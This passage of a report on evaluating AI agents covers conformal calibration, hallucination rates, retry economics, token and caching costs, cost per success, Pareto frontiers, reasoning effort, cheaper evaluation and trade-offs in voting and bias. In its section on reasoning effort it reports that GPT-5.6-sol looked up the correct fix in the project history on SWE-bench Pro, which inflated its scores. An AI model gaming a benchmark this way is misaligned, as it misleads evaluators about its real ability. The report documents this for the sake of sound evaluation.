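Requiring three runs to agree doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. *Conformal* methods set a cutoff from examples with known answers and guarantee a maximum rate of a certain kind of error. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, describes a version that needs only the system's answers:

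1. Ask the system each of n questions ten times. Group identical answers and rank them by how often they appear.
2. Record the rank of the first acceptable answer. If none is acceptable, record the place after the last answer, which stands for "none of these".
3. Choose a permitted miss rate, α. Sort the n recorded ranks from lowest to highest and find the one at position k, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
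4. For each new question, return that many of the top-ranked answers, including "none of these" if the list reaches it.

With 99 questions and a permitted miss rate of 10%, k is 90. Suppose the most frequent answer is right on 85 questions and the second most frequent on another eight. The 90th-lowest rank is then 2, so the system returns its top two answers to each new question. The guarantee holds because a new question from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of ranking no higher than the 90th.

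The 90% guarantee means that at least 90% of the lists contain an acceptable answer or include a correct warning that none of the ten runs found one, not that 90% of the system's answers are right. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4.1 needed only its most frequent answer, which was right 95.6% of the time. On MMLU, it needed its two most frequent answers. The lists met the guarantee 98% of the time, but only 83.8% contained a right answer, and 88.6% carried the warning.

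Across three of Mouzouni's five benchmarks, 72% to 90% of lists had the warning, so a person who checked every flagged list would have to review most of the agent's answers. The warning is this common because ten identical answers fill only the first place on the list, which leaves "none of these" in second. A list can therefore have the warning even when all ten answers are correct.

The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it can hold overall while the system does badly on a rare type of request. It is an average over possible sets of examples too, so the rate for any one set can fall below the target. Mouzouni calculates that, if the scores have no ties, with 50 examples and a 90% target there is about an 11% chance that the true rate for new questions is below 85%.

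The key assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning the examples and the new tasks could swap places without changing the probabilities. It fails if someone hand-picked the examples, if the developer updates the agent or if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a shop's cutoff misses 5% of ordinary returns and 40% of gift returns. If gifts are 10% of returns during testing, the overall miss rate is 8.5%, within a 10% limit. If gifts rise to 50% of returns in January, the overall miss rate rises to 22.5%.

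After an update to the agent, the shop needs to recalibrate with fresh runs. If only the mix of tasks has changed, it can reweight the old examples. In January, each gift return should count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each ordinary return 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. This requires a good estimate of the new mix and enough gift returns among the old examples.

Mehta found that agreement between runs gave about the same trade-off between coverage and accuracy as a conformal cutoff, and cites the lack of a calibration set as an advantage. But a company would need labelled questions to learn that three matching answers meant 88% accuracy for GPT-5 and only 73% for Gemini. Mouzouni's experiments used models that answered in a single turn, so they don't show how useful the lists would be for an agent that works in several steps.

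### How often leading models guess

A model can also abstain without any cutoff by declining to answer a question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares models, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is:

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of its answers were false.

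In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Older rates aren't comparable, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

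Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If partial answers are rare, these figures are enough to estimate coverage:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy when it answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 91% | 87% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 79% | 50% |
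| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 93% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus, but it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Its rate is high because it has few questions left to abstain on. Out of every 100 questions, Fable gets about 21 more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and 7 more wrong. Fable is the better choice of the two unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

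The 3,000 open questions described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* test factual recall rather than performance on agent tasks. Each model attempts each question once, without tools, whereas an agent could look up many of the answers. An agent may also need to abstain partway through a task, after it has changed some records, and a test of factual recall doesn't show whether it would stop in time.

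### When a retry pays

Abstaining prevents errors, but a retry can also add successes. Its effect depends on four numbers:

- P(g), the share of tasks that trigger a retry
- e, the error rate among the answers that trigger one
- r, the share of those errors that the retry repairs
- h, the share of right answers that the retry spoils.

Among triggered tasks, a share e × r change from wrong to right and a share (1 − e) × h change from right to wrong. So:

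gain in accuracy = P(g) × [e × r − (1 − e) × h]

Suppose 30% of tasks trigger a retry, 60% of those answers are wrong, and the retry repairs 40% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, 300 trigger a retry. Of the 180 wrong answers, 72 become right, and of the 120 right answers, 12 become wrong. The net gain is 60 successes, or 6 points:

0.3 × [0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1] = 0.06

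If each retry costs $0.50, the 300 retries cost $150, or $2.50 per extra success. The company may also have to pay for a confidence score on every task. At $0.10 per task, the scores add $100 and raise the cost of each extra success to $4.17.

The same formula works for escalation. Suppose a person charges $4 per task, corrects 90% of the errors and spoils 2% of the right answers. Escalation then raises the success rate by 16 percentage points and costs $7.52 per extra success, excluding the cost of the confidence score. Compared with retrying, escalation adds about 100 successes for another $1,050, or about $10.50 each. A company that values a success at $9 should therefore retry rather than escalate, even though escalation would also be worth more than it costs.

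A score with better discrimination can raise e, the error rate among the answers it flags, but it doesn't show how many of those errors a retry will fix. If low confidence mostly marks tasks that the agent can't do, a retry will fix few errors, and escalating to a stronger model or a person is a better choice.

The trigger can also be another model's review of each answer, but that review may miss most of the errors. In Mouzouni's tests, GPT-4.1 judged answers without seeing the correct ones and approved 38% to 94% of the wrong answers. At the 94% rate, only 6% of the wrong answers would be retried.

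### A good warning that repaired nothing

Sethi tested retries with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in MiniHouse, a text game where an agent moves around a house and handles objects. The system checked each action with the three rewordings described earlier and replaced it with a new sample if fewer than half of the replies matched.

In a test that ran each of 30 tasks once, agreement between the replies predicted success with an AUROC of 0.99, but the agent solved the same 11 tasks with or without the check. In a second test with three runs per task, both versions succeeded in the same 33 of 90 runs, so the 4.32-fold increase in calls brought no extra successes.

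This is strong evidence that good discrimination doesn't have to lead to repairs, but weaker evidence that such a check never helps. Only 26 of the 30 tasks were distinct, so the results can't rule out an average effect of up to about 11 points. Sethi also didn't record how often the check replaced an action in these tests, so the replacements may have failed or there may have been hardly any.

A later experiment with the larger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did record this. On 60 GSM8K problems, three checking methods never replaced an answer. Each still solved one more problem than the plain agent, but this was chance, because the model gave different answers to identical requests on that problem.

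On 60 MiniHouse tasks, the same methods replaced 1.3% to 4.3% of actions, and successes rose from 52 to 54 or 55. A simpler method reached 56. It sampled two actions, sampled up to two more if those differed, and took the most common one. It used about 14 calls per task, compared with 19 to 25 for the checking methods. The differences in success are too small to rank the methods, but a company should compare any confidence-based retry with simple voting before paying for it.

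### The error budget

Sethi's GSM8K comparison could not have produced a significant result even with a perfect check. As with flips in a bias test, only changed outcomes provide evidence, and gains and losses are equally likely if the check has no real effect. The probability that all n changes go the same way, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × 0.5ⁿ

Repairing five errors without introducing any gives p = 0.063, and repairing six gives p = 0.031. A method that introduces no errors therefore needs at least six repairs to get below the usual 0.05 limit. The plain model had solved 56 of the 60 problems, so even repairing all four errors would have given p = 0.125.

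Sethi calls the number of initial errors the *error budget*, because it limits how many repairs a test can find. Once the plain agent has run, the tester can check this number without any further runs. If there are fewer than six errors, the tester needs more tasks or harder ones.

Six errors are only the minimum, because a real retry won't fix them all. Sethi calculates that a test with 60 tasks would detect a true improvement of 5 points only 7.9% of the time, even if the retry never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks. The retry in the worked example gains 6 points but also makes some right answers wrong, so detecting its improvement equally often would take about 180 tasks.

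The more accurate an agent is, the more tasks it takes to test whether retrying helps, because there are fewer errors to repair. An agent with 98% accuracy makes about six errors in 300 tasks, so a retry would have to repair all six for the improvement to be statistically significant. Testing only on tasks that the agent has already failed saves money, but it makes any retry look good. An unstable agent will succeed on some of those tasks just because it ran again, and the test will miss any right answers that a retry would have made wrong. A fairer test includes tasks that the agent originally got right, compares the retry with a plain second run and reports how often the retry was triggered.

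## Measuring what an agent costs

The retry examples used a fixed price for each run. The real price depends on how many steps the agent takes and how much text it reads at each step. A company may also have expenses that aren't on the model provider's bill.

### What to count

Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for *output* tokens, which the model writes, than for *input* tokens, which it reads. Output includes the reasoning that many models write before they act, even when users can't see it. Agents use far more input than output because the scaffold usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that software repairs took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and that input made up most of the cost.

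Providers make rereading cheaper by *caching*, or storing text the model has already processed. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol's July prices as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Storing text in the cache cost $6.25 per million tokens, 1.25 times the input price, and reading it back cost $0.50, a tenth of the input price.

Suppose a run takes 20 steps. The first prompt has 10,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns 1,500. Over the whole run, the model reads 580,000 tokens, only 48,000 of them for the first time, and writes 10,000. In millions of tokens, the cost is:

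without caching: 0.58 × $5 + 0.01 × $30 = $3.20

with caching: 0.048 × $6.25 + 0.532 × $0.50 + 0.01 × $30 = $0.87

Pricing all input at the full rate would overstate the cost almost fourfold, so a cost report should list new input, cached input and output separately. It should also include tool fees, such as those for web searches and rented computers.

Elapsed time matters when somebody is waiting for the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts time next to accuracy for OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, turn waiting into money:

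cost of waiting = tokens written / tokens per second / 3,600 × hourly wage

The formula values a user's waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. An agent that writes 60,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second takes ten minutes, which costs $5.59. For GPT-5.6 Terra on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost at every setting compared. This estimate is only right for a user who sits idle. Someone who does other work while waiting loses much less, and a job that runs overnight may have no waiting cost. The formula also leaves out the time that tools take. It is safer to report the minutes and let readers price them.

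Testers should time agents under normal conditions. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of virtual machines at once for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and they warn that providers' rate limits may have distorted their timings.

Staff time for checking results can easily cost more than everything else. Two minutes of review at $30 an hour costs $1, about 13 times as much as GPT-5.6-sol's average run on ThinkingBox.

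Labelled data and training are one-off costs, so a company has to spread them over the runs it expects. Labelling 200 examples to set a confidence cutoff, at ten minutes each and $30 an hour, costs $1,000. The 360 GPU-hours for the bias fix by Demir and colleagues would cost $1,080 at $3 an hour. This $1,080 adds $1.08 per run over 1,000 runs, but only about a tenth of a cent per run over a million.

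### Why a cost needs a date

For ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues priced each model's tokens at the cheapest suitable offer on 20 September 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. GPT-5.6-sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At the July list prices, the same tokens would have cost 2.5 to 3 times as much. At those prices, if the other models' prices stayed the same, GPT-5.6-sol would fall from first of 18 models on cost per success to between eighth and tenth.

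The exact position depends on the mix of input and output tokens, but the ThinkingBox cost table gives prices and totals without token counts. With the counts, anyone could recalculate the result at today's prices. Prices can change a lot after a model's release, as when the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80%.

List prices alone are also a poor guide to what a run will cost. On ThinkingBox, Qwen3.8-27B's tokens were 4 to 10 times cheaper than GPT-5.6-sol's, but its average run cost 16% more because it used more tokens or benefited less from caching. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a larger study by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, in which the model with the lower list price cost more to run in about a third of 336 comparisons.

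Token counts can't replace prices, because models split text into tokens differently and a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. A useful report includes both token counts and prices, with the date and source of the prices.

### Cost per run, per success and per repeatable task

*Cost per run* is total spending divided by the number of runs. Estimating it well takes many runs because the cost can vary widely, even for the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each of 500 software tasks four times with eight models, and the most expensive run of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The mean is the right average for a budget because it includes the cost of the few very expensive runs, which barely affect the median.

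*Cost per success* is total spending, including on failed runs, divided by the number of successful runs. Leaving out failed runs would understate the cost, especially since they often use more tokens. All eight models used more tokens on the tasks that none of them could solve than on the tasks that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* describes the same calculation, dividing the full cost of completing the work by the number of tasks that met the required quality.

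Li and colleagues add a third measure, total spending divided by the number of tasks that the agent passed in all 20 runs. For GPT-5.6-sol, the three are:

cost per run = $800 / 10,140 = $0.079

cost per success = $800 / 6,278 = $0.127

cost per all-20 task = $800 / 82 = $9.76

| Model | Total cost | Cost per run | Cost per success | All-20 tasks | Cost per all-20 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
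| GPT-5.6-sol | $800 | $0.079 | $0.127 | 82 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $870 | $0.086 | $0.131 | 128 | $6.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $926 | $0.091 | $0.177 | 38 | $24.36 |
| Kimi-K3 | $1,406 | $0.139 | $0.242 | 68 | $20.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,721 | $0.170 | $0.291 | 231 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,206 | $0.316 | $0.475 | 241 | $13.30 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $59 | $0.006 | $3.13 | 0 | undefined |
| o3-pro | $36,803 | $3.63 | $18.80 | 4 | $9,201 |

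MiniMax-M2.5 has by far the cheapest runs, but only 19 of them succeeded, so each success cost more than six times as much as one from Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol has the lowest cost per success of the 18 models, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra beat it on cost per all-20 task. GPT-6 Astra ranks eighth on cost per success but second on cost per all-20 task, because it passed almost three times as many tasks in every run as GPT-5.6-sol did. GPT-5.4 ranks first, but its lead is uncertain because its count of 128 all-20 tasks has a margin of about 20 either way, so its cost per all-20 task could be anywhere from $5.90 to $8.00.

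These costs are estimates based on token use. They leave out negotiated discounts, the simulated customer, the grader, the servers and any harm from failed runs. They also leave out staff time, which would change the order if someone reviewed every run and each review cost more than 5 cents. GPT-5.4 would then have a lower cost per success than GPT-5.6-sol, because it needs fewer runs, and so fewer reviews, for each success.

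The cost per task passed on every run also depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose an agent costs $0.10 per run, always succeeds on 50 tasks, and succeeds 90% of the time on each of another 50. With five runs per task, the test costs $50 and the agent passes about 80 tasks every time, at a cost of $0.63 per passed task. With 20 runs, the test costs $200 and the agent passes about 56 tasks every time, at $3.57 per passed task. The same agent looks almost six times as expensive with 20 runs, so these figures are only comparable between tests with the same number of runs.

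The $9.76 figure includes the cost of 20 runs of every task, even the 425 that GPT-5.6-sol failed at least once, so it also isn't the price of a dependable result. The model passed the other 82 tasks in all 20 runs. A company that could identify such tasks and gave the model only those would pay roughly the cost of one run per task.

Training can lower the cost per all-20 task. Reinforcement learning by Kundu and Milletari raised the number of such tasks for Qwen3.8-27B from 38 to 107. If its runs cost the same after training, the cost per all-20 task would fall from $24.36 to $8.65, excluding the cost of the training.

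### Retrying until a run succeeds

Cost per success has a second meaning when an agent can keep trying. Let c be the cost of a run and p its chance of success. The first attempt always costs c. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the agent is back where it started, with the same expected cost E still to come:

E = c + (1 − p)E, so E = c/p

An agent that costs $0.10 per run and succeeds 80% of the time has an expected cost of $0.125 per success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed this expected cost, which they call cost-of-pass, as a general measure of what models are worth. They calculate it separately for each problem and compare it with the cost of hiring a human expert, whom they assume to be almost always right. If a model can't solve a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite and the expert is cheaper.

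Their results for models from 2024 and early 2025 show that the cheapest choice depends on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B. For problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the average cost was $2.03 with o3-mini and $15.33 with Llama 3.1 8B, if the expert handled each problem where that was cheaper. These figures are somewhat low, because a company wouldn't know in advance which problems to send to the expert.

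The formula c/p requires someone or something to recognise a success. Without a reliable check, the agent has to stop after one attempt. Average spending per success is still $0.125, but one customer in five gets a wrong result.

It also assumes that failures do no damage. An agent with success rate p fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it succeeds. If each failure costs d, then:

expected cost = c/p + d × (1 − p)/p

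If a shop loses $30 on every wrong refund, an agent with an 80% success rate has 0.25 failures per success. These failures add $7.50 to the $0.125 cost per success, so the price of the model hardly matters.

Finally, every attempt at a task must have the same chance of success, so an average over different tasks can mislead. Suppose each run costs $0.10, and an agent always succeeds on one task but succeeds only 10% of the time on another. One run of each costs $0.20 and produces 1.1 successes on average, or $0.18 per success. Retrying until success would cost $0.10 for the first task and an average of $1.00 for the second, or $0.55 per task. On ThinkingBox, GPT-5.6-sol failed all 20 runs on each of 67 tasks, so a company couldn't expect to get every task done for $0.127 each.

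### The Pareto frontier

Developers can easily raise an agent's accuracy by running it many times or using a larger model, so comparing agents on accuracy alone favours whoever spends the most. Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that evaluations should control for cost, and recommended plotting accuracy against it. An agent is on the plot's *Pareto frontier* if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

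A model is on the ThinkingBox frontier if its pass@1 is higher than that of every model with a lower cost per success. GPT-5.6-sol is on it because it has the lowest cost per success, at $0.127, with a pass@1 of 61.9%. GPT-5.4 is next, at $0.131 and 65.4%. The following nine models by cost are all less accurate than GPT-5.4, so they are not on the frontier. The third and last model on it is Claude Opus 5, at $0.475 and 66.5%.

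The frontier is almost flat at its expensive end. Over the whole test, Claude Opus 5 cost $2,336 more than GPT-5.4 and had 115 more successes, or about $20 for each extra success. Its lead in accuracy is well within the margin of error, so it may not belong on the frontier.

Which models are on the frontier also depends on the choice of axes. With cost per run on the horizontal axis, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 join the frontier because they are cheap, though less accurate. With cost per task passed in all 20 runs on the horizontal axis and the share of such tasks on the vertical axis, the frontier consists of GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol drops out because GPT-5.4 is cheaper and more consistent.

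A year after *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven. On average, less than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. When they plotted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks. It was on the dollar frontier for only one, so a price cut could have made it much more competitive.

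The scaffold can affect an agent's cost as much as the model does. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, GPT-5 cost $171 with the SeeAct scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with Browser-Use. The two agents' accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

### Does more reasoning pay for itself?

Many models have an *effort* setting that controls how much they reason. A higher setting means more output tokens and often more steps, and the model rereads the conversation at each step. If a higher setting quadruples the cost, the success rate must also quadruple to keep the cost per success the same, which is impossible for an agent that already succeeds more than 25% of the time. For most agents, high effort therefore makes each success more expensive on average, and is worthwhile only if the extra successes justify the extra money.

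Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties. The split is close to even, each comparison generally used one run per task, and "high" effort for the Claude models meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens. The result is good evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help the tested models, but weak evidence that it reduced their accuracy.

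Newer tests have found clear gains from more effort. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in a simulated organisation, going from low to the highest effort raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 26.3 points and that of GPT-6.2 Astra by 13.5. The cost per run also rose, from $1.70 to $7.33 for GPT-6 Astra and from $1.05 to $7.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. In *OpenVLHarness* (2026), more effort raised GPT-6 Luna's average over 22 sets of visual questions in every scaffold, but a better scaffold helped more and cost less. The new scaffold scored 56.5 at medium effort for $0.92 per 1,000 questions, while the best rival scored 48.8 at maximum effort for $5.15.

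The highest effort setting is often harder to justify than the middle ones. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 analyse data from a particle physics experiment, and scored it against an expert's analysis. At low effort, it never scored above 11%. It averaged 36% at medium effort, 49% at high and 38% at maximum. A session cost $34 at medium effort and $69 at maximum. Each level had only three sessions, and scores at medium ranged from 8% to 89%, so the results can't be used to rank the upper three settings.

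A test can't show that more effort improves an agent's score if the agent already gets full marks with less. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks at all five effort levels on each of two programming tasks, though on one of them the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

Sun and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with eight models on two sets of exam questions and two sets of agent tasks. To measure wasted spending, they compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every level of reasoning effort. The most expensive level cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on SWE-bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased, partly because it went from about 15 model calls per task to 28. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. In one comparison, GPT-5.6-luna cost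 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

The researchers also found that some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from cheating. The original SWE-bench Pro tasks included the project's history, which could contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked at that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at its extra-high setting. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at that setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

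They propose instead to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only after a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%, compared with always using the highest effort. But the method allows a second attempt at every failed task and the fixed setting doesn't, so any second attempt would probably produce part of the gain. The method also needs a reliable way to detect failures, which here was the benchmark's own grader.

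Effort labels aren't comparable between models. OpenAI's *Builders guide to GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at "low" beat GPT-5.5 at "high" on one agent test, so a company that changes models should test the effort levels again. It also shouldn't assume that an expensive run was a careful one. When Bai and colleagues ranked four runs of the same task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

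### What testing costs, and how to cut it

In June 2026, running the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once cost $715 to $935 per model for three leading models, according to figures in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Running each task twenty times would cost about $14,000 to $19,000 per model. Testing the 18 models on ThinkingBox cost about $57,600, including $36,800 for o3-pro alone.

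One way to reduce the cost of an evaluation is to use fewer tasks. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails can't help to rank them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. In tests on agents whose results weren't used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods ordered at least 90% of agent pairs correctly on average.

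The predicted scores themselves were much less accurate. Predictions from the smaller set explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the agents were similar to earlier ones, but only 65% when they used unfamiliar scaffolds. A company can use the smaller set to make a shortlist, but not to estimate how often an agent will succeed. Results on tasks of medium difficulty are also the most likely to vary between runs, so the smaller set would probably make agents look less stable than they are.

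Choosing tasks at random can work almost as well for ranking agents as choosing them carefully. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), using 15 random tasks per benchmark cut the estimated cost by 82% and gave an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the full results, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 30 tasks, the correlation was 0.98. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that carefully selecting 40 tasks added little to the accuracy of the ranking but reduced the error in the scores.

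The share of a benchmark's tasks needed to rank agents in the same order as the full benchmark varies a lot. *cua-speedrun* (2026) needed 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, but 52 of the 63 in its successor, OSWorld 2.0.

A high rank correlation can also hide mistakes in ranking the agents a buyer is choosing between. Placing a strong agent above a weak one is easy, but with the variances used earlier, running 15 tasks once each gives a standard error of 13 points, far too large to separate two close competitors. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses a more practical standard, checking whether the cheaper test picks an agent that fits the budget and isn't measurably less accurate than the best affordable one.

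Stopping a run once its result is clear also reduces cost. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23, then tested it for another 22 steps. Their method trains two small programs on other agents' past runs of the same benchmark. One predicts success and the other predicts failure, based on signs such as repeated edits and error messages. The run stops when either program's confidence is high enough.

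On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted their results with 95% accuracy. It saved 26% of steps and about a third of input tokens. The wrong predictions affected just under 2% of all results, and some of the errors canceled out, so agents' success rates changed by only 1.1 points on average. The ranking of the 16 agents stayed almost the same. Across all three benchmarks, the method saved 13% to 26% of steps, with an average error in success rate of about one to two points.

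That error is small enough for a quick check during development, but it is about as large as many published improvements. The method also needs a large collection of graded runs, which a company with its own new test won't have. And a run that stops at step 23 has no final cost, so testers still have to let runs finish to measure cost or its stability.

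## Choosing an agent when the measures disagree

One agent is rarely the best on accuracy, stability, bias, confidence and cost at once, and improving one measure can worsen another. Some of these conflicts follow from arithmetic, so no method avoids them, but others come from a particular method and may disappear with a different one.

### Model size and stability

Larger models are usually more accurate, but they may not be more stable. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as stable as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more.

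Comparing models from one family gives a fairer test of size. In the office tasks that Yagubyan ran ten times each, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 for the stability of its tool order and 0.81 for the stability of the details it passed to the tools, compared with 0.91 and 0.69 for the larger GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini also beat GPT-4o on both scores. With only 19 tasks, the margins of error overlap, so the smaller models may not be steadier, but there is no sign that the larger ones are.

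Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku* and Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2* cover a small model from 2024 and a much newer one on the 26 clean τ-bench tasks:

| | Accuracy | Outcome stability | 1 − ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.2 is far better calibrated than Haiku but hardly more stable. Its better calibration probably comes from higher accuracy rather than a better ability to tell when it is right. If both models are overconfident at every confidence level, each one's average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 88% for both Haiku (0.205 + 0.671) and GPT-5.2 (0.603 + 0.272). Much of Haiku's stability comes from failing consistently.

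A larger or more accurate model need not be unstable. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3.8-27B more accurate and more stable on ThinkingBox without changing its size.

### Buying stability with votes

An agent can attempt a task three times and act on the majority result. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

For a task with an 80% success rate, the majority is right 90% of the time, and the chance of five correct results in a row rises from 0.33 to 0.58. For a task with a 20% success rate, the majority is right only 10% of the time. Voting can make an agent much steadier without making it more accurate. Across these two tasks, outcome stability rises from 0.36 to 0.63, while average success stays at 50%.

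Mehta found that three votes raised accuracy by 2 points at most, and that ten votes changed it by between −0.4 and +4.4 points. Those figures are a good reason not to pay for extra votes just to improve accuracy. But they don't measure how much steadier the voted answers were, which is what a company that needs repeatable decisions would be paying for.

Repeating whole runs always costs more than a single run, but it needn't cost three times as much. If the agent stops when its first two runs agree, it reaches the same majority result with an average of 2.3 runs on the 80% task.

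Voting can also make bias worse. Suppose an agent approves borderline requests from one group 50% of the time and identical requests from another group 39% of the time, for an impact ratio of 0.78. With a majority vote of three, the approval rates become 50% and 34%, and the ratio falls to 0.68. A company that adds voting should repeat its bias test with voting on.

### Repeatability and variety

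Lowering the temperature can make runs almost identical at no extra cost. Mehta ran 20 questions five times each at several temperatures. At 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 1.7 different sequences of actions per question, and Gemini 3 Pro took 2.2. At 0, both averaged 1.0, and accuracy stayed at 85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini.

The drawback is that further runs become useless. If every run gives the same result, pass@k equals pass@1, so retrying a failed task doesn't help. Developers also can't use disagreement between runs to detect errors. Claude still got 15% of answers wrong at a temperature of 0, but a rule that abstains when three runs disagree would catch almost none of those errors. A developer can partly avoid this problem by using a low temperature for the run that acts and a higher one for a few trial runs that only measure confidence.

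### Abstaining more often on some groups

A company might let an agent act only when its confidence is at least 90% and send every other request to staff. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. The models had to pick the user's intention from 59 options. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

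In one request, the user asked for the time. The model picked the right option in all three languages, but its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an answer without waiting for a person.

If automatic handling counts as the benefit, the impact ratio for Swahili is 0.36 / 0.59, or 0.61. Two common checks, the error rate on handled requests and expected calibration error (ECE), would not reveal this disparity. The error rate was at most 8.2% in any language, and gpt-6-luna's ECE in every other language was within 1.8 points of its ECE in English.

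Part of the gap follows from accuracy. If the company permits an error rate of α among the requests the agent handles, then even perfect confidence scores can't raise coverage above a certain limit:

maximum coverage = accuracy / (1 − α)

At a 5% error rate, gpt-6-luna's 78% accuracy in English allows coverage of up to 82%, and its 60% accuracy in its weakest language allows up to 63%. The actual gaps between languages were wider. With a separate cutoff for each language, set for a 5% error rate, coverage was 57.8% in English, 40.5% on average in the other languages and 9.8% in Javanese. Much of the shortfall in the other languages must therefore come from confidence scores that are worse than in English at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

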